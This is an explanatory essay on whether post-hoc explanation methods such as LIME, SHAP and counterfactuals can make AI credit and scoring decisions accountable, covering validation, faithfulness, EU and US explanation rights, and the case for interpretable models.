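# Can Explanations Make AI Decisions Accountable? Validating Post-Hoc Explanation Methods Before Relying on Them

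## What post-hoc explanations are and what accountability asks of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Organisations use these explanations when nobody can tell from the model itself why it produced an output, which is often the case with the models that banks, employers and hospitals use to score people. Engineers have long used them to find faults in models. Lawmakers, supervisors and companies now also see them as a way to hold someone accountable for a model's decisions.

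Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan. Software turns the details on the form into an approval score between 0 and 1, the score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses. The applicant wants to know which details counted against them, whether the bank recorded those details correctly, and what they could change before applying again. The bank's regulator is less interested in a single application. It needs to know whether the model's risk estimates are sound across all the bank's loans, and whether some group of customers fares worse without good reason. A court hearing the applicant's complaint must decide whether the bank broke a particular rule in this case, and it needs evidence that both sides can examine.

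### The decision function and why it can be hard to read

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "decision function" for the rule that turns the form into a score. The function, written f, takes the applicant's recorded features x (income, debt, years in the job) and returns a number f(x), which the bank compares with its cut-off. In older software a person wrote the rule, but in a machine-learning system an algorithm finds it by adjusting numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of past cases.

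Some models are interpretable, meaning that their own workings serve as the explanation. A short decision tree is a chain of if-then questions, and a linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A neural network is harder to follow because it passes the features through layers of units that combine them in non-linear ways, so the effect of one feature, such as income, depends on all the others. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights. Someone could read all 941 and still not know why the network predicted a lower grade for one student than for another. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial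 regulators, cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Companies have reasons to keep their models secret, and a bank that buys one may know little about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a 2024 survey by two British financial authorities in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that whether a model is a "black box", the usual name for a model people cannot read, depends on the person. Developers may understand a model's arithmetic while a credit expert sees no economic sense in it and a customer understands none of it.

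An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model behaves across all cases. The applicant needs a local explanation, while the supervisor mostly needs a global one. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that most of the methods were local, explaining single predictions. The most common output was feature importance, also known as feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number representing its contribution to the result.

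### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

LIME is a feature attribution method that needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a curve too complicated to describe as a whole may still look nearly straight close to one point. For the refused loan, the software makes thousands of copies of the application with altered details, such as a different income or a smaller debt, and runs each copy through the decision function to get its score. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real application, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Then it fits a linear model to the weighted scores, with a cap on the number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they might show that, for applications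 much like this one, the score drops steeply as debt rises and hardly changes with years in the job.

LIME's user must choose the distance measure, the width σ and the cap, and the explanation can depend on all three. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a straight line may not describe the decision function faithfully if the function bends sharply even close to the case. A good fit near one applicant doesn't guarantee a good fit near the next. Wachter and colleagues found that such local approximations could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model had a single input.

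*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a different method, SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features, and the result is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. SHAP starts from the average, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes with each. Because that change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages each feature's change over every possible order.

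Suppose the average approval score is 0.5. The expected score is 0.4 given only this applicant's income, 0.3 given only the debt, and 0.1 given both, which is the score the applicant received. The two features can be added in two orders, income first or debt first.

| Order in which the features become known | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
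| Debt, then income | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Mean (the SHAP value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two values add up to −0.4, the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. With n features, each feature's value is a weighted average of how much the model's output changes when that feature is added to each possible set S of the other features. The change from S has the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, so with two features both weights are one half. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

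Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, only this division has three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. The proof doesn't settle what "knowing only the income" means, and Günther and colleagues describe the two usual answers. The observational version averages the score over people who share the applicant's income, using those people's debts. The interventional version keeps the applicant's income and averages the score over debts drawn from the whole population.

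The difference between observational and interventional SHAP matters when features are correlated. A decision function might use only debt, in a population where people on low incomes tend to owe more. Learning that the applicant has a low income then lowers the expected score, say from 0.5 to 0.4, because it makes heavy debt more likely. Learning the applicant's debt lowers it to 0.1, whatever the income. Observational SHAP gives income −0.05 and debt −0.35, while interventional SHAP gives income zero and debt −0.4. A court that wanted to know whether the bank had used income would get opposite impressions from the two methods.

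The applicant can't learn what to do from either version. The −0.15 is an average over situations in which the debt is known or unknown, and nobody can use it to work out the score at an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, the bank refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000.

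To find such a statement, the software keeps the model's weights fixed and varies the application. It looks for an altered application x′ that minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score the applicant would have wanted and d measures how far x′ is from the real application x. The software raises λ step by step until the new score is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features.

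Wachter and colleagues also showed how much the choice of distance measure affects the result. Using the law-school network, they looked for the changes that would bring a student up to the average predicted grade. For a student with an undergraduate grade average of 2.7 and an admission-test score of 18.3, an unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Rescaling each feature by its spread gave a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1. Both answers are true of the network, but only the second describes a possible student. A refused borrower may likewise have several routes to approval, and whoever picks the distance measure influences which one the borrower hears about. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

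### Accountability as a relation

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to apply than the everyday one, since people often use "accountability" to mean openness or good conduct in general. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as public embarrassment. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

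Bovens had public bodies in the European Union in mind, but his scheme fits the refused loan reasonably well. The actor is an organisation, never the software, though it may take some work to establish which one. The company that supplies an AI system is its provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions about people is its deployer. A bank that bought its scoring model can blame the vendor, which can in turn blame how the bank set the model up. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and courts often get around it by holding the organisation as a whole responsible. The applicant can ask questions but can seldom impose consequences, and so depends on a court, an ombudsman or a supervisor to act as the forum.

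On this view, a SHAP value or a counterfactual can contribute to the first stage, in which the actor informs the forum. It describes how a function behaves, but the bank has to justify wider conduct, including buying the model, choosing the data and setting the cut-off. In the next stage, the forum questions the actor's account and needs some way to test it. Günther and colleagues make the same point about legal rights to an explanation, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. They argue that a developer cannot simply invent the explanation, and that there should ideally be a way to verify or contest it.

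Forums also need different things, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to another. Much confusion comes from treating four separate claims as one.

An explanation may support a claim about how the decision was reached, for instance that the applicant's debt lowered the score more than their income did. This claim is about the decision function, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the decision.

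Even an accurate explanation of a decision is not enough to show that the decision was correct. Suppose an application is refused after a clerk enters the applicant's debt as £40,000 instead of £4,000. An accurate explanation would attribute the refusal to heavy debt. The applicant might notice the mistake on seeing the figure, but would need the loan statement to prove it. Contestability, a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it corrected, depends on such evidence as well as on the explanation.

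Whether the decision was lawful depends on a legal standard that no explanation method contains. Explanations can still supply relevant facts. For black students, the counterfactuals from the law-school network involved changing the student's race, which showed that the prediction depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no influence, because it describes only one of many dependencies. Even proof that race influenced a decision does not settle whether the decision was lawful, since the law may allow a justification. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues prefer to use statistics from many decisions.

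The final claim is about what would change the outcome. This kind of advice, known as recourse, treats the present decision as correct and holds only for the current model. If the bank retrains the model in the spring, an applicant who has worked their way up to £45,000 may find that the threshold has moved.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and validation

All four uses assume that the explanation describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce fluent, sensible reasons for a model's outputs, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model produced the outputs.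 Jacovi and Goldberg worry in particular about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge may take the stated reasons for the real ones and follow the prediction when it is wrong, an error known as over-reliance.

An explanation can also seem implausible yet accurately describe what the model did. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on either subject. The classifier was in fact relying on such words, because 99% of the training messages containing "Posting" came from the atheism group. Someone who rejected implausible explanations would have discarded the one that revealed this fault.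 As Nauta and colleagues note, a strange-looking explanation may point to a flaw in the model or in the explanation method, and nobody can tell which by looking at it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

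Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation can be. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a simpler model matched the original completely, the original would be interpretable, so any explanation of a true black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that a simplification always loses something, but they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a method should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given task or group of cases. Their framing seems better, because a counterfactual makes a claim about one altered application, and anyone who can run the model can check that claim exactly without understanding the rest of the model.

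Faithfulness alone is not enough either, since a statement can be true of a model without being informative. Many different decision functions could have produced the refusal a person receives. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows these down to a simpler set, meaning that the remaining functions are, as a group, less able to fit random noise.

Banks already validate their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American bank regulators, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, partly by comparing its outputs with what later happened. For a loan model, that means checking whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid. Validating an explanation method means testing, before use, whether the method supports the particular conclusion that people will draw from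 it. If the bank plans to tell applicants what income would have secured approval, it can check by running the altered applications through the model. If a supervisor plans to infer from SHAP values that a model makes no use of race, the method must first be shown to detect the use of race in models that do use it.

Success in one kind of validation is little evidence of success in the other. A model that predicts repayment very well can come with misleading explanations, and a faithful explanation can describe a bad model. In practice the two kinds of validation overlap, because the American guidance allows banks to use "interpretability measures" when they assess whether a model's design is sound. A bank that uses an untested explanation method for this is checking an unvalidated model with an unvalidated method. It also can't check the explanations against repayment records, as it can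 the model's predictions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct among the limits of these techniques. How far tests can make up for this is a separate question. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, one in three papers introducing explanation methods offered no evidence beyond individual examples that looked convincing.

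## The view that explanations let people hold decision makers to account

Supporters of explanation rights argue that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know why it went against them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, describes an explanation as the minimum people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. BEUC is concerned about power as well as information. A bank knows how it scored an applicant and the applicant doesn't, so without a right to an explanation, the bank decides how much anyone else learns.

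### The case for explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, made the legal case in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), starting from how the law treats human decision makers. The law tends to demand reasons when a decision has affected someone else, knowing whether it was mistaken has some value, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. A refused loan usually meets the first two conditions, and an applicant with a clean repayment record may well meet the third. The law does not demand reasons for every decision, because giving them takes time and can reveal what a decision maker may legitimately keep private.

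Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should tell people which factors mattered most, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently. A bank can answer these questions without publishing its model, just as a loan officer can explain a refusal without a brain scan. They concluded that, for the time being, the law should hold AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as people. Software has one advantage, because a bank that has kept the model and the application can run them again a year later, whereas a loan officer has to rely on memory.

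Wachter and colleagues had similar aims when they proposed counterfactual explanations, which they wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. They expected companies to resist disclosing their models and doubted that most people would learn much from the disclosure. A counterfactual avoids both difficulties because the bank reveals only a fact about one applicant's case. An applicant who earns £50,000 and hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows at once that the bank has the wrong figure.

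Selbst and Barocas were more guarded in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable if nobody can state the rules it follows, and nonintuitive if the rules make no sense to people even when stated. Explanations mainly help with inscrutability. Once a lender reveals the basis of a refusal, people can use what they know about the world to judge it. Most will understand why a model marks applicants down for heavy debt, but some will suspect that it is using address as a proxy for race if it marks them down for living on one side of a railway line. But intuition is little help with a pattern that nobody can interpret, and people may accept a bad rule because they can think of a story that fits it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to document how they built a model and why they made those choices, which brings their proposal close to accountability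 in Bovens's sense.

A duty to explain could also influence companies before anyone complains. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that what a credit-scoring firm tells one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long. A firm that expects customers to ask for explanations may design its scoring differently, or be less willing to rely on a very opaque model. This is a plausible prediction about incentives, but not a finding about what firms have done.

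### The two European judgments

Lawyers long disagreed about whether European law contained a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an "explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the disagreement in two cases about credit scores.

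The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

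On SCHUFA's reading of the law, nobody could have given her the information. The agency would have owed no explanation because it had made no decision, and a lender generally doesn't know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The ruling offers a practical answer to Bovens's problem of many hands because it places the duty to explain on the organisation that holds the information. But if a lender gives the score only modest weight among other evidence, the agency can still argue that it didn't make the decision.

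In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU considered what such an organisation must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy and lost in an Austrian federal court in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they considered that the company had already told her enough. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the assessment that led to the refusal.

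CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

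The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result in their case. According to its press release, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let the person see which of their data the company used. A company can't satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, and it can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court said the purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

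The CJEU also remarked that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for a company to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Bauer and colleagues take this to mean that the Court had counterfactual explanations in mind. That is a natural reading, but the CJEU left the finding to the Vienna court, and it was discussing whether such information would be transparent and intelligible, not whether it would reveal an error. A counterfactual about CK's address, for instance, would not have told her whether her age or sex also counted against her.

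The CJEU ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court, which has the power to impose consequences, may therefore see material that the person never does. An Austrian law denied access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR.

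The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that it is true, because it feared that a company could otherwise provide false information. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, had answered that people must be able to verify an objective link between the method and the result. The CJEU did not adopt that test. It required an account of the process "actually applied", so a company that sends a false explanation breaks the law. It also told Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the score it had sent CK. But it did not require anyone to test an explanation before a company sends it. An authority that examines alleged secrets does so to balance interests, not to check whether the explanation matches the model. CK had grounds for suspicion only because what the company told her contradicted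 what had happened to her, and she might never have gone to court over a more believable account.

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. It wrote that a general description of a scoring procedure would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's case. It said it would apply the ruling immediately and reminded companies that it could fine them for failing to provide the information.

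### Three European rights compared

Two newer EU laws also entitle people to explanations. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer lending, and the AI Act covers decisions based on certain AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
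|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation responsible for the data processing, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |
| Who can ask for it | A person subject to an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | A person similarly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
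| What it must cover | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Whether it covers decisions that a human makes with AI help | Usually not, unless the human draws strongly on an automated score | Yes | Yes |
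| When it applies | Since May 2018 | From 20 November 2026, through national laws | From 2 August 2026 |

The differences matter most when a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. Suppose a loan officer considers an AI-generated risk score along with several other documents and refuses the loan. The officer's involvement may take the refusal outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the applicant can still ask the lender for an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive. If an employer's AI system helps to reject the same person's job application, they can't use the directive and would turn to Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

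The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before most of the act was due to apply. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for the high-risk systems relevant here do not apply until 2 December 2027. But the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so on the face of the text it already applies.

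For sixteen months, deployers must give explanations, but providers do not yet have to design their systems so that deployers can interpret the output. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed. A bank facing a request under Article 86 could argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk yet, and the applicant could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted people to wait.

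None of the three provisions requires anyone to verify that an explanation is true before the applicant receives it. The directive requires an explanation to be "clear and comprehensible", and the AI Act requires it to be "clear and meaningful". An applicant can judge whether an explanation is clear but cannot tell whether it is faithful to the model. The directive also gives the applicant a valuable right to request a review of the assessment and the decision, but reconsidering whether to lend the money does not test whether the explanation correctly describes why the model rejected the application.

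The gap would matter less if explanation methods were reliably correct. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared the demands of several areas of European law with the properties of current methods. They found that different areas of law require different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet any of these requirements. The main weakness was correctness, their term for faithfulness, which most methods do not guarantee. Comparing the results of several methods can help expose errors, but they add that there is no established way to proceed when the methods disagree.

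### The American duty to state reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must generally give the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not merely tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

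The American duty is in some ways stronger than its European counterparts. It applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and applicants receive a notice even if they don't know that the lender used a model. Congress meant the duty to expose discrimination as well as inform borrowers, since a lender that must commit to a reason finds it harder to hide an unlawful one. In other ways the duty is weaker. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. A notice can meet this standard by listing "length of employment" as a principal reason, even though the applicant can't tell whether another six months in the job would have been enough.

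A feature attribution method such as SHAP seems well suited to producing these notices, because the lender can state the features that lowered the score most as its reasons. But the observational and interventional versions of SHAP can rank the same features differently, and a lender that picks the wrong version for its purpose may give the wrong reasons. The commentary accepts more than one procedure for selecting reasons, so a lender has to test the one it uses.

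In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

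The 2022 circular came closer than any of the European provisions to requiring that someone verify the explanation. In a footnote, the bureau said that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The lender does the checking itself and the applicant sees only the result, but the bureau treated the truth of the explanation as something that needs evidence. The footnote is a fragile basis for such a requirement because a circular is guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the act or the regulation. Lenders would still have to state the actual principal reasons without either circular, but nothing else in these rules explicitly requires them to validate post-hoc methods.

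### Whether a technical explanation can be legally sufficient

Some lawyers object that even a perfectly accurate explanation would not be the kind the law requires. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that a legal explanation needs both an intelligible account of causes and a justification in terms of norms, and that most machine-learning systems can provide neither. On this argument, counterfactuals don't turn a statistical inference into a legitimate decision. The paper discusses the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", for deciding whether an explanation is legally adequate. It accepts that explanations can help people audit systems but holds that they are not a sufficient legal basis for accountability.

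The refused borrower's case illustrates the objection. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" states a fact about the decision function, but it names no rule that the bank is prepared to defend. A judge who rejects a claim names a rule and says why the facts fall under it, so the losing party can dispute either part. The bank may have no reason for the £45,000 threshold except that the training algorithm produced it, and the applicant still doesn't know whether it is a reasonable basis for lending.

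The objection is right that describing a model does not justify its decisions, but it is less convincing as a case against explanation rights, because the law can require the justification separately. For example, the German statute at issue in the SCHUFA case allows the use of a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant to predicting the behaviour in question. The German court doubted whether that provision was compatible with the GDPR, but a provision of this kind can supply a standard for judging decisions. An applicant can learn from an explanation that the agency used their address, and the statute obliges the agency to show that addresses are relevant. Without the explanation, the applicant might never know to ask. The arguments of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, and of Selbst and Barocas, need explanations to play only this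 more modest role, though an explanation achieves little without such a standard.

Some also worry that the laws are too vague to enforce. Terms such as "meaningful information" and "main elements of the decision" give a bank little idea of what to write. The usual reply is that courts and authorities will define the standard case by case, as they have with many other open-ended legal terms. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* examines cases in which courts and data protection authorities across the EU are working through the scope and content of the GDPR right and how to balance it against other interests. It argues that their answers can guide the reading of the AI Act, which leaves many of the same questions open. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports the reply because it lists what a company must and must not do under a phrase that scholars had disputed for years.

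However, case law develops slowly. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her case over a €10-a-month phone contract in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to have the ruling enforced when the CJEU decided in 2025. Few people would persist for so long. Rather than wait for such cases, BEUC asks the EU for clear guidelines that link the right to an explanation with the right to complain and encourage companies to provide explanations without being asked.

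Courts also decide only the disputes that people bring to them. The case-by-case approach therefore works well when an explanation is missing, vague or contradictory, because the applicant can see that something is wrong. It works much less well when an explanation is clear, specific and false, because the applicant has no reason to sue and so no court decides how the company should have checked it.

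A trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies could fill this gap. Bauer and colleagues, who suggest treating explanations as a public good, propose that such an intermediary produce reports on how the scoring works. With access to the model, it could run the altered applications itself, without relying on the company's account or making the model public. Whether it could vouch for what it told an applicant would depend on its access and the quality of its tests.

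## The view that accountability should not rest on post-hoc explanations

An intermediary that tested explanations would still be working with a model that nobody could interpret. Some critics think accountability needs a firmer basis. One group wants organisations to make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. Another would let organisations keep uninterpretable models, provided they can show how well those models work.

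### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and Afroogh and colleagues later took it up. If an explanation matched a bank's black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead, so if the bank still needs the black box, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong about theirs.

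This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model, which counterfactuals don't do. Even when an explanation does imitate the model, the bank can run both on the same application and see whether they give the same result.

Agreement is not enough, though, because two models can reach the same result from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can reproduce the scores without working the way COMPAS does.

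By Rudin's count, COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people filling in the questionnaire get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. Her alternative is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its true and false positive rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS.

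CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ set at 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A defendant can check the prediction against a birth certificate and a criminal record. A judge can also see what the list leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

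Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a short public rule can match a long secret one. It is weaker evidence about complicated models learned from data, although Rudin cites other studies in which those did no better at predicting rearrest.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, add a legal argument that bears on the proposal by Doshi-Velez and colleagues to hold AI to roughly the same standard of explanation as people. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge wrote down but can't find out whether they were the judge's real motives. Babic and Cohen think the law tolerates this because people often don't know their own motives, and it makes no sense to demand the impossible. An interpretable model's actual reasons are available, so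 the law doesn't need to accept a substitute. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that adds an applicant's admission-test score divided by 100 to their grade average divided by 2, and admits everyone whose total exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a perfect 4.0 average knows they need a test score above 150, and nobody has to explain the decision afterwards.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

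Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a model simple enough to read does not necessarily predict less well, especially when the data have meaningful features such as income and debt. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and one that she had helped to build won a prize. She also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

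Babic and Cohen summarise a mathematical argument on the other side. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall and may be worse. Rudin answers that a limited dataset usually allows many different models to predict about equally well. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but neither establishes how much accuracy a particular bank would lose by using an interpretable model.

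*TabArena* (2025) gives some idea of how interpretable models compare with other methods on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records). It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. The top method scored 1,569 and the best linear model 919, which means the top method should win about 98% of the time. But Elo reflects only how often one method beats another, so a method can rank far higher while winning by tiny margins. Linear models are also the least flexible kind of interpretable model.

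A stronger candidate is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds up the curves' values. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared the EBM's AUC with that of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. For a loan model, AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Across 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, a difference of 14 correctly ranked pairs in 10,000. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, another tree-based method, on a collection of datasets where the task was to predict a quantity.

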